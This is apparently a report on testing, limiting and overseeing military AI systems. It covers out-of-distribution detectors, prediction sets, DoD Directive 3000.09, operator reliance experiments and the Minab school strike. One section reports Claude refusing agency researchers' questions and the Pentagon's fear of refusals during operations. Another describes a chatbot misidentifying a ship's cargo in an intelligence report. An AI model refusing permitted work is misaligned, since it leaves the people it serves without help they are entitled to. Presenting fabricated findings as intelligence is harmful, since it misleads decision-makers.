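A total of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a total of 6 gives 0.998. A snow-covered boulder might have sharper edges than any vehicle in the training pictures and so get a total of 6. The score only covers two options, "vehicle" and "no vehicle", with no third option for a picture unlike anything in training.

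A separate detector for unfamiliar inputs tries to supply that third answer. One common design takes the list of numbers, x, that the network computes from a picture just before its final answer. The developers record the average of these lists over the training pictures, μ, and a matrix, Σ, that describes how the numbers vary together. For each new picture, the detector computes

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

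which is the squared distance from the average, adjusted for how much each number normally varies. If the developers set the alarm at a distance that only 1 percent of familiar pictures exceed, 10,000 familiar pictures will produce about 100 needless warnings.

The detector may also fail to flag a hazard. The network may have learned during training to ignore the background, so its numbers may hardly change when the background turns white. A vehicle under a well-designed net may produce the same numbers as an ordinary bush, so the model reports nothing and the detector flags nothing. For a known hazard such as snow, a thermometer, a weather report and a check by the crew are easier to test than a learned detector. The detector is more useful for hazards that nobody has listed, but testers have to measure it on kinds of picture that its developers did not use to tune it.

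### Prediction sets

Another way to express doubt is to report several possible answers. A method called conformal prediction produces a prediction set, a list of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent. The simplest version works like this:

1. The team sets aside n pictures with known labels that the model did not learn from.
2. For each picture, it subtracts the model's score for the correct label from 1. A large result means that the model gave the correct label little weight.
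3. It sorts the results and takes the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 pictures, that is the 90th smallest. Call it q.
4. For a new picture, the system lists every label whose score is at least 1 − q.

Suppose q is 0.8, so the system lists every label that scores at least 0.2. A clear picture might score 0.94 for tank, 0.04 for lorry and 0.02 for bus, so the set is just "tank". A hazy picture might score 0.48, 0.37 and 0.15, so the set is "tank or lorry". The drone's software could pass on single-label sets as cues and send those with more than one label to an analyst.

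The 90 percent follows from a counting argument. If the new picture comes from the same source as the 99, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, and if it is, the correct label is in the set. The argument holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate.

The method requires the new picture to resemble the old ones. In unfamiliar snow, the model might give "no vehicle" a score of 0.97 for a picture of a tank, and the prediction set would contain only that wrong label. Prediction sets widen when the scores are spread out, so a confident error leaves them narrow.

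The 90 percent is also an average across the original test mix. It is consistent with sets that contain the correct label 94 percent of the time in clear weather, 80 percent in haze and 60 percent in snow. The team can calculate q separately for each kind of weather, but with only 50 snow pictures, the true rate in snow could easily be 4 points above or below its target.

The guarantee also does not hold for single-label sets considered separately. Suppose that out of 100 pictures, 40 get sets that list every possible label, and so must include the correct one, while 60 get a single label, which is wrong for 10 of them. Then 90 percent of all the sets contain the correct label, but only 83 percent of the single labels are correct. An officer who reads "90 percent" beside a single label would trust it too much.

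### What happens when a limit trips

Every enforced limit needs a fallback, the action the system takes when it reaches the limit. For the vehicle model, the display can remove the boxes and warn the analyst to search by eye. Without the warning, an empty screen could mislead the analyst, as in the convoy example. Fallbacks for machines that move are harder to choose. Stopping is usually safe for an autonomous truck on a test range, but it could be fatal in an ambush.

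If the model switches off below 5 kilometres of visibility and haze keeps visibility near that limit, the boxes will appear and vanish every few seconds. Engineers avoid this by setting separate limits for switching off and switching back on. The model might switch off below 5 kilometres and come back on only after visibility has stayed above 6 kilometres for five minutes.

The US Air Force used enforced limits with a fallback when it let learned software fly the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. Engineers had built the X-62A to imitate other aircraft, so it already let experimental software command the controls while monitors checked for dangerous states. If the software exceeded preset limits, the monitors could disconnect it and return control to a safety pilot in the cockpit, who could also disconnect it at any time.

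In April 2024 DARPA announced that the aircraft had made 21 test flights with learned software between December 2022 and September 2023. The team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code in that time. In September 2023 the software flew close-range dogfights against a crewed F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres and then attacks. DARPA reported that the safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights.

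The 21 flights are good evidence that a team can change and fly a learned pilot quickly inside a protective layer, but weaker evidence about the learned pilot itself. Even if all 21 had used identical software and none had needed the safety pilot, they would rule out only intervention rates above about 13 percent per flight. The software changed between flights, which weakens the evidence further. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A during a mock dogfight in May 2024, and the Air Force later prepared several F-16s for further autonomy tests. In 2025 it began flying uncrewed fighter prototypes, whose fallback has to work without a safety pilot on board.

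### Limits on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) makes some of these limits policy for autonomous weapons, meaning those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Testing, training and procedures must give sufficient confidence that such a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame, a geographic area and other relevant environmental and operational limits that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

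The directive also requires that, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses communications, it does not choose targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

These rules require a mechanism for enforcing limits but don't set the numbers, so if a commander never states an area or a deadline, the mechanism has no such limit to enforce. The vehicle model falls outside the rules for autonomous weapons as long as it only marks pictures for an analyst. If developers put it in a drone that attacked what it marked, they would have to build the sheet's limits on place, time and visibility into the weapon's design.

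The policy is also narrower than people often assume. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the previous version, points out that the directive puts most proposals for autonomous weapons through a demanding review by senior officials, but neither bans such weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the 2023 version does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in armed drone operations, and wants the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers.

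A presidential memorandum in early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. Just Security still described the update as pending on 24 July. The deadline would have fallen in early September, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording should check for a newer text.

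### The report on the Chinese ship

Directive 3000.09 concerns weapons, but a false statement in an intelligence report can also lead to the use of force. The CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a case in which this nearly happened. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air. Officials then examined the intelligence more closely, found that an analyst had produced it with a chatbot's help, and stopped the operation.

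Nobody has publicly established which chatbot it was. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* says CNN could not find out whether the tool was commercial or made for the government. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says it is unclear whether GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own platform, was involved.

According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, a special operations analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports instead that the analyst gave the chatbot both the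 public and the secret material.

The second use may have done as much harm as the first, because the standard format would make a chatbot's answer look like any other report, and readers would have less reason to ask where the claim came from. A limits sheet for the chatbot could have allowed it to suggest questions about a manifest but forbidden it to identify cargo. Software could help enforce this by blocking a report's release unless each claim links to an original source and any AI-generated text is labeled. Somebody would still have to read each source, because a link does not guarantee that the source supports the claim.

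The public accounts do not show whether the analyst broke an existing rule. Intelligence experts quoted by Hindustan Times said that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards, with no common standard for verifying the output. The evidence is also limited. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes CNN's account to four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command involved has given its own version. Three senators have asked inspectors general to investigate, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* cautions that the material the senators released does not independently establish what went wrong.

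### Whether a supplier may set limits

In the vehicle example, the user's own commander sets the limits. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, went to court over limits set by a supplier. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, issuing the formal decision on 3 March. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that he acted under two separate laws, and that the government could then bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products.

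The Pentagon argues that soldiers cannot depend on a tool whose maker may refuse a lawful mission. According to the evidence summarised in Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development, in remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). These restrictions are wider than the two that MeriTalk describes.

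Anthropic bases one of its limits on reliability, a reason any test official would recognise. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. In challenging the Pentagon's designation of the company in court, Anthropic has argued that the law requires evidence of malicious intent, that it had no proper chance to respond, and that the Pentagon punished it for speaking publicly. In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it warns that the ruling against it gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. MeriTalk reports that seventeen former national security officials support a rehearing, arguing that companies cannot keep their commitments to safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes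 can lead to such a designation.

Testers can examine whether a model is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon, so excluding that use is similar to an aircraft maker's limits on speed and load, which armed forces already accept. The exclusion of mass surveillance raises the questions of whether a government should conduct it and whether a company may decline to help, which testing cannot settle.

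The Pentagon has good reason to treat an unexpected refusal as a failure mode. Testers can look for refusals before fielding, list them on the limits sheet, and freeze the model so that the supplier cannot change it without a new test. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm critical of the ruling, says that Anthropic later resolved the refusals cited in court. The firm also says that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. These points weaken the case that the model might fail without warning during an operation, but they don't resolve the disagreement over who decides which missions are acceptable.

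The courts have so far split. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found that the second law does not require malicious intent. Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, and the majority considered that enough.

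Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. At that time, the petition was still pending and the second designation remained in force. Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the work that Anthropic refuses to support.

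## Training operators to rely on a system as far as the tests allow

An analyst may read on the limits sheet that the vehicle model is not authorised in snow, and still relax when the model marks no vehicles in a snowy image. Another may read the same sheet and stop using the model even in clear weather, where it finds 92 percent of vehicles (an invented figure, like all those for this model). Justified confidence requires avoiding both mistakes. Experiments with officer cadets suggest that some people adjust their reliance when told how much a system has been tested. There is much less evidence that people adjust it correctly to a specific weakness.

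### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong, often because of automation bias. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, someone acts on a wrong output, such as a box that marks a tractor as a tank. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the system gave no alert, for example when the model misses a tank in snow and the analyst doesn't look for one.

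Under-reliance, or rejecting a system's output when it is right, can also kill people. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for reluctance to follow software even when it has the better record. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that answer under extreme stress.

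Researchers can measure over-reliance and under-reliance by asking people for a first answer, showing them advice and letting them change their minds. Suppose an analyst judges 200 pictures this way, and the advice is right on half of them. On the 100 pictures with wrong advice, the analyst's first answer is right 80 times. The analyst abandons 12 of those 80 answers, so the over-reliance rate is 15 percent. On the 100 pictures with right advice, the first answer is wrong 30 times. The analyst keeps 18 of those 30 answers, so the under-reliance rate is 60 percent.

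The results depend heavily on the denominator. Dividing both counts by all 200 pictures would give 6 and 9 percent, making the analyst look almost faultless. Counting every unchanged answer as a rejection on the pictures where the advice was right would give 88 percent, because that includes the 70 pictures on which the analyst agreed with the advice from the start.

Neither rate determines how often the analyst ought to give way. Suppose the model flags a picture in which the analyst sees no vehicle. If the two make their errors independently, the odds that a vehicle is there are

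b/(1 − b) × R/F × (1 − A)/(1 − G)

Suppose the model has its usual recall of 92 percent and false alarm rate of 5 percent, while the analyst's rates are 80 and 2 percent. When the model reports a vehicle and the analyst sees none, the alert has about a 4 percent chance of being right if one picture in a hundred shows a vehicle, and about a 62 percent chance if 30 in a hundred do. The analyst should therefore usually overrule the model on a quiet patrol, unless missing a vehicle would be so harmful that even a 4 percent chance justifies another look. During an enemy advance, the analyst should usually believe the alert. Training therefore has to cover how common targets are as well as how accurate the model is.

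### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In the largest of these experiments, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether it supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They also varied whether people were told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or was still undergoing it.

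People changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had finished testing, but only by about 2 percentage points. The description had the most effect on people who already trusted AI. It also affected people with perfect practice scores, who changed their answers about 20 percent of the time when the AI was described as tested and 16 percent when it was described as still in testing.

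People with a little background in AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. The estimated chance was 20 percent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 percent for those with slightly more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore make soldiers rely on a system more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn did not test this, since they compared people who already differed in background and did not train anyone.

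Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer when the adviser was fully tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
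| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (modelled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The top two rows are the best evidence that soldiers listen to test results. Cadets followed a fully tested adviser nearly twice as often as one still in testing, while the comparable civilians made no real distinction. (The same paper's summary statistics put overall switching at 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians, so the comparison between groups is safer than the exact levels.)

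But paying attention to test reports justifies confidence only if the reports are accurate. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the supposedly well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other one. The cadets had no way to know this, and they trusted the supposedly well-tested adviser more. If a supplier exaggerates its testing, soldiers who respond sensibly to test reports will be misled more than soldiers who ignore them.

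Cadets also accepted wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were much better at the task, while the civilians scored little better than chance during practice. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the civilians had also taken the test three years before the cadets and came from several countries. An experiment that randomly assigned cadets to training would test the explanation much better.

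The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to use. Kahn and colleagues report "algorithm aversion" in 44.4 percent of cadets' rounds and 45.1 percent of civilians', and conclude that rejecting right advice is more common than accepting wrong advice. Judging by the number of rounds, they also seem to have counted people who had agreed with the advice all along. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 rounds in total, and the analysis has 516. About half of those, or 258, should have had right advice, so the 229 cases of aversion would be 89 percent of them, much like the misleading 88 percent in the invented example. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how often cadets rejected useful advice.

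It also leaves out omission errors, because participants always answered before seeing any advice. Those errors are the main concern for the vehicle model in snow.

### Stated trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers read descriptions of military AI systems, whose features he varied at random, and rated how much they trusted each system. He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust). Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and software shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. The number of civilian deaths affected trust more than precision or autonomy did, and average trust fell to 0.47 when deaths were highest.

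These officers did not intend to defer to machines. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But the survey gave them no advice to accept or reject, so it measured their intentions. The West Point experiment shows that behaviour can differ widely from intentions. On a questionnaire about AI in general, cadets and civilians had almost the same average trust, 0.61 and 0.59, yet civilians accepted wrong advice more than twice as often as cadets. A commander who checks a unit's reliance with a questionnaire could easily miss that its members accept wrong advice.

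### Soldiers who held back

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a much larger study of soldiers, found the opposite of automation bias. The Journal of Conflict Resolution published it online on 2 July, and the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced its abstract in *AI for Military Support* (2026), an August post on his blog, Schneier on Security. The researchers built a close replica of an AI system that supports military targeting and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

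In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what is evidently the same work, which he did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave them more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but calls this a single study with clear limitations.

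The result weakens the common claim that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. It does not establish that participants relied on the system correctly, because willingness to strike does not measure whether a decision was right. If they approved too many strikes whatever the source, comparing the two sources would not reveal it. Closing the gap is an improvement only if the extra information led to better decisions, and it could instead have made participants more comfortable with bad recommendations. According to the abstract, explanations made participants evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully, which is a better sign than higher approval alone.

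Some leaders in the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 Taiwan simulation also held back, slowing down to question the system, but this was under-reliance only if the system's advice was good.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, compared the decisions of 81 Australian officer cadets with known right answers. The cadets had to protect a reconnaissance team with a simulated remote weapon. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which someone appeared with, for example, a rifle or a camera. They were to click to shoot if the person showed hostile intent. Some clips had labels that imitated image-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

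The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right or wrong. In one set of clips, cadets were much less likely to decide correctly when the person held a camera instead of a rifle, so they sometimes chose to shoot people who were holding cameras. A correct label could have helped them, but they seem to have relied on their own eyes. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

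The researchers had warned every cadet that the labels might be wrong, and they suggest that this may have led some to ignore the labels entirely. They could not test this because they had no comparison group without the warning. If they are right, a general warning can lead people to ignore good advice as well as bad.

### Briefings, planted errors and simulation

A useful briefing on the vehicle model would tell analysts that it misses about half of the vehicles in snow, so an empty screen means little and they should search by eye. That is much more specific than "the labels may be wrong". Trainers could show some of the 26 vehicles missed in the snow test and ask analysts to find them.

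To give analysts practice at catching the model's mistakes, trainers add pictures with known answers to an exercise, including some that the model gets wrong. Afterwards, the trainers tell the analysts which mistakes they caught. In an invented example, trainers test three groups on pictures where the model is right in clear weather and wrong in snow.

| Group | Accepted the model's right answers in clear weather | Accepted its wrong answers in snow |
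|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 95% | 80% |
| General warning | 60% | 45% |
| Briefing and practice on snow | 93% | 25% |

The general warning nearly halves over-reliance in snow, but it makes analysts reject 40 percent of the model's correct answers in clear weather. If four pictures in five are clear, these analysts respond correctly to 59 percent of the model's answers, compared with 80 percent for analysts who had no briefing and 89 percent for the group that practised on snow. A trainer who measured only how often analysts caught the model's mistakes would have judged the general warning a success.

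The planted errors should therefore occur where the real ones do. If trainers scatter them evenly, analysts will learn that the model is unreliable everywhere. If every snow picture contains an error, analysts may learn to reject the model's correct alerts in snow as well. Trainers should also keep one kind of failure, such as vehicles under nets, out of the lessons and use it in the final exercise. This is the same precaution as the independent test set. If analysts have only memorised the faults they practised on, their training will not help them when the enemy does something new.

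None of the experiments described here trained people with planted errors, so the case for the method rests on reasoning and on the example of pilots who practise failures in simulators. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Michael Hay, a US Army psychologist, proposes that the Army gather its own evidence through experiments at its combat training centres. Units would work with AI that is wrong, slow, silent or manipulated by an enemy, which he compares to navigating with a map and compass when GPS fails. Researchers would vary fatigue, stress, pace and how the system presents its output, such as a confidence score, a ranked list or a colour. If a sleep-deprived unit made far more errors with AI than a rested one, the limits sheet should cover hours without sleep as well as conditions such as snow.

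Hay also argues for training whole teams. He describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews followed them more often than crews with paper checklists did, and talked less among themselves before deciding. An exercise that tests analysts one at a time would not reveal that team members had stopped checking each other's work.

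Practice before live use can also lead operators to take more risks if nothing goes wrong. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, recommend introducing AI early in training so that operators gain confidence in it through repetition. Yet they describe behavioural adaptation, in which people take more risks with equipment they believe to be safe. Drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front. Analysts could respond similarly to months of exercises in which the vehicle model never failed. Christianson and colleagues would counter this by teaching operators about the system's limits and their own tendency to take more risks, and by monitoring operators as well as the software. Planting a few errors each month would show whether the analysts were still checking.

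### Pfaff's objection

In his August 2026 commentary, Pfaff argues that greater reliability can make these problems worse. He draws on *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by John Zerilli and others, who say that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable. People who only monitor a dependable system lose concentration and skill, while a system that frequently fails keeps them alert. Pfaff sees a paradox in this, because AI is valuable for taking over mental work, but people get worse at work they no longer do.

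Some evidence supports this. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Whether the more reliable system is more dangerous overall depends on how much vigilance people lose. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of pictures wrong and analysts catch 70 percent of its errors, so 3 percent of pictures end in an uncaught error. A more accurate model gets 5 percent wrong, but analysts relax and catch only 20 percent of the errors. Then 4 percent of pictures end in an uncaught error, and the more accurate model is more dangerous. But if a third model gets only 1 percent wrong, at most 1 percent of pictures can end in an uncaught error, even if nobody checks anything.

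That reassurance holds only while conditions stay the same. If snow pushes the third model's error rate to 45 percent, analysts who catch 20 percent of errors let through mistakes in 36 percent of pictures, compared with about 14 percent for analysts who still catch 70 percent. Commanders can keep a reliable system inside its operating envelope and use planted errors to keep analysts alert without adding real ones. They should not choose worse software, which soldiers may ignore, as the Australian cadets apparently did with the labels.

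Pfaff's other argument, that reliability is a poor standard for plans and forecasts of enemy intent, is harder to answer. He draws on the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who distinguish puzzles, which have a right answer, from mysteries, which do not. Trainers can teach an analyst to distrust the vehicle model in snow because they know where the vehicles were. But they have no answer key for a campaign plan, so they have no clear way to measure whether someone relies on the plan as a whole too much or too little.

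When Pfaff judges the whole team of people and machines, he asks how well it fits its environment. A team fits well if it detects and presents the relevant information, produces plausible explanations, and revises them when events contradict them. Commanders would also watch for signs that the team's understanding of events was becoming less accurate. These criteria are sensible, but Pfaff gives no threshold at which a team fails, and a war may provide few chances to learn from a failure.

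The best reply is that much of a plan consists of puzzles about things somebody can check, such as distances, fuel, bridge loads and the reported positions of units. Trainers can plant a bridge that is too weak for tanks in a proposed plan and count how many staffs notice. They can also run many simulated campaigns against an enemy who is free to adapt, giving half the teams the planning software. That would measure something close to what Pfaff means by fit, and the Pentagon's guidebooks already recommend operational tests of this kind.

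Such trials could justify letting a staff use the software to draft options and check supplies. They could not show that its forecast of a particular enemy's intentions was right, or that its preferred plan was the best. Training should cover this limit, because correct distances and fuel figures may lead staff to trust a plan's guesses about the enemy more than they should.

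## Keeping the decision with a person

Training can make an analyst less likely to accept a wrong alert, but it can't give the analyst more time, a second source or permission to refuse. Commanders have to provide those. Decision authority is a named person's power and duty to approve, change or refuse an action, along with the means to do so, and an approval button provides only a small part of this.

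### What a person needs in order to decide

| Need | For the vehicle model | How testers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | The picture, its age, the weather, and the model's recall in that weather | Ask reviewers afterwards what they knew about each target |
| Independent evidence | A radar track or a picture from another source | Plant a wrong alert and see whether the other source exposes it |
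| Time | Enough minutes to study the evidence | Time careful reviewers, then compare with the busiest hour |
| Power to refuse | A refusal stops the strike, and nobody punishes it | Plant mistaken targets and follow what happens to each refusal |
| Responsibility | A named officer answers for the result | Check that the log records who saw what and who decided |

A person can have time to decide, independent information or responsibility for the outcome and still have little control if the others are missing. An analyst who has ten minutes but sees only the model's cropped picture may confirm that the object looks like a tank without learning that it is an inflatable decoy. An officer who will be blamed for a mistake, but has only seconds to decide and no other source of information, lacks the means to make the decision responsibly.

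A commander can't tell from the approval rate whether reviewers are judging each target. If they approve all of 500 proposed targets, they may be careless, or the list may be good. Planting errors in the list can help show which. If exercise planners add ten mistaken targets and the reviewers reject only two, they are catching about 20 percent of such mistakes, though ten cases give only a rough estimate.

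### How tests and limits give the decision back

In the invented example, the drone's analysts search for vehicles that a brigade may shell. The limits sheet can bring people into the process at fixed points:

1. Before the flight, the commander reads the limits sheet and the test results behind it, then authorises the search or refuses it.
2. When visibility falls below 5 kilometres, where tests showed that the model is weaker, the software calls for a radar search of the same ground.
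3. When snow begins, the software removes the boxes and the analyst searches by eye.
4. If the model and the radar disagree about a vehicle, no strike request goes forward until someone has resolved the disagreement with further evidence.
5. The commander receives the request with both sources, their age and the limits that apply, and approves, changes or refuses it.

At the invented rates given earlier for haze, the fourth step stops the process for 38 percent of real vehicles, because only one of the two sources finds them. Both sources find another 56 percent. If the brigade has nobody to resolve the cases where the process stops, the commander will either lose those targets or quietly drop the rule.

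Analysts can treat a report from either source as a reason to look, since checking both sources' reports misses only 6 percent of vehicles. Gunners should fire only if both sources report the vehicle or a person has resolved the disagreement.

### Approving a strike and approving a system

An officer who approves each strike decides on one target at a time, using the evidence for that target. If the officer instead approves a system's use within bounds, they decide beforehand what it may attack, where and for how long, and the system may then act many times without further approval.

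Tests can inform the second kind of decision, because it concerns a whole group of cases. Suppose developers put the vehicle model in a weapon that attacks whatever the model marks, and a commander considers releasing it for two hours over an area with 20 military and 200 civilian vehicles. At the model's clear-weather rates, the weapon would attack about 18 of the military vehicles and 10 of the civilian ones, so the mistaken attacks would be foreseeable. Over an area with only two civilian vehicles, the expected number of mistaken attacks would be 0.1, or about one in every ten such missions, but the commander would first need good evidence that only two were there.

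Approving each strike gives a person more control than setting bounds in advance if they have enough time and evidence for each decision. But an officer who studies an area for three hours before setting the bounds may make a more informed decision than one who approves 200 strikes in an afternoon. The officer who set the bounds can't respond to a bus that enters the area afterwards, which is why Directive 3000.09's requirements on time and area matter for autonomous weapons.

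### Seconds for each decision

The vehicle model raised 587 alerts in the invented example with rare targets. One analyst who checks them all in an eight-hour shift without breaks has about 49 seconds for each alert. If half the alerts come in the two hours that the drone spends over a town, the analyst has about 24 seconds for each of those.

If a proper check takes three minutes, checking all the alerts takes about 29 hours, which is work for four analysts. The commander could instead raise the model's threshold. Suppose this lowers recall from 92 to 80 percent and the false alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent. The model then produces 179 alerts, which gives one analyst 161 seconds for each, but it misses 12 more of the 100 military vehicles. A commander should decide deliberately, before the shift starts, whether to make that trade.

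The same sum became a public issue in the 2026 war with Iran. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports senior US officials as saying that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation. The Decoder gives a similar number, roughly 1,000 on the first day, but for targets the system "suggested" rather than targets struck.

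A day has 86,400 seconds, so one person who took 1,000 targets in turn would have 86 seconds for each. That is a poor estimate of the actual review time. Teams can work in parallel, and the time for each target is

number of teams × time available / number of targets

Forty teams working in shifts around the clock would have about 58 minutes for each target. They could also start before the war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who said that the Minab compound was probably on a list built over decades, and that reviewers would have checked such targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

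Other reports suggest the time was still short. Planners added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the attack, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. People familiar with the Pentagon's review said Maven had cut much of the work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. None of these accounts gives the number of reviewers or the time they spent on a target, so the review of a particular target could have taken much more or much less than 86 seconds.

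Even with parallel teams, a single officer who must approve every target still has 86 seconds for each, unless the approvals began earlier or other officers share them. Forty teams that consult the same outdated record will all reach the same wrong answer, however long they have.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The building stood next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of the base. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Bloomberg. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers. Bloomberg counts two Tomahawk missiles, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three hits on the compound.

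Public evidence supports the main facts. Only the United States is known to have used Tomahawks in this war, and weapons analysts matched fragments from the site to that missile. Commercial satellite images show that builders had separated the school from the base by 2017, and one from 2018 shows bright walls and a football pitch.

Anonymous officials are the main source for what went wrong inside the American military. The fullest account comes from Bloomberg's interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, summarised in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. The officials said intelligence analysts noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

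The officials also blamed the rush to finalise targets and deep cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. At Central Command, which ran the campaign, the team had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site before the strike, and the rules did not require such a review.

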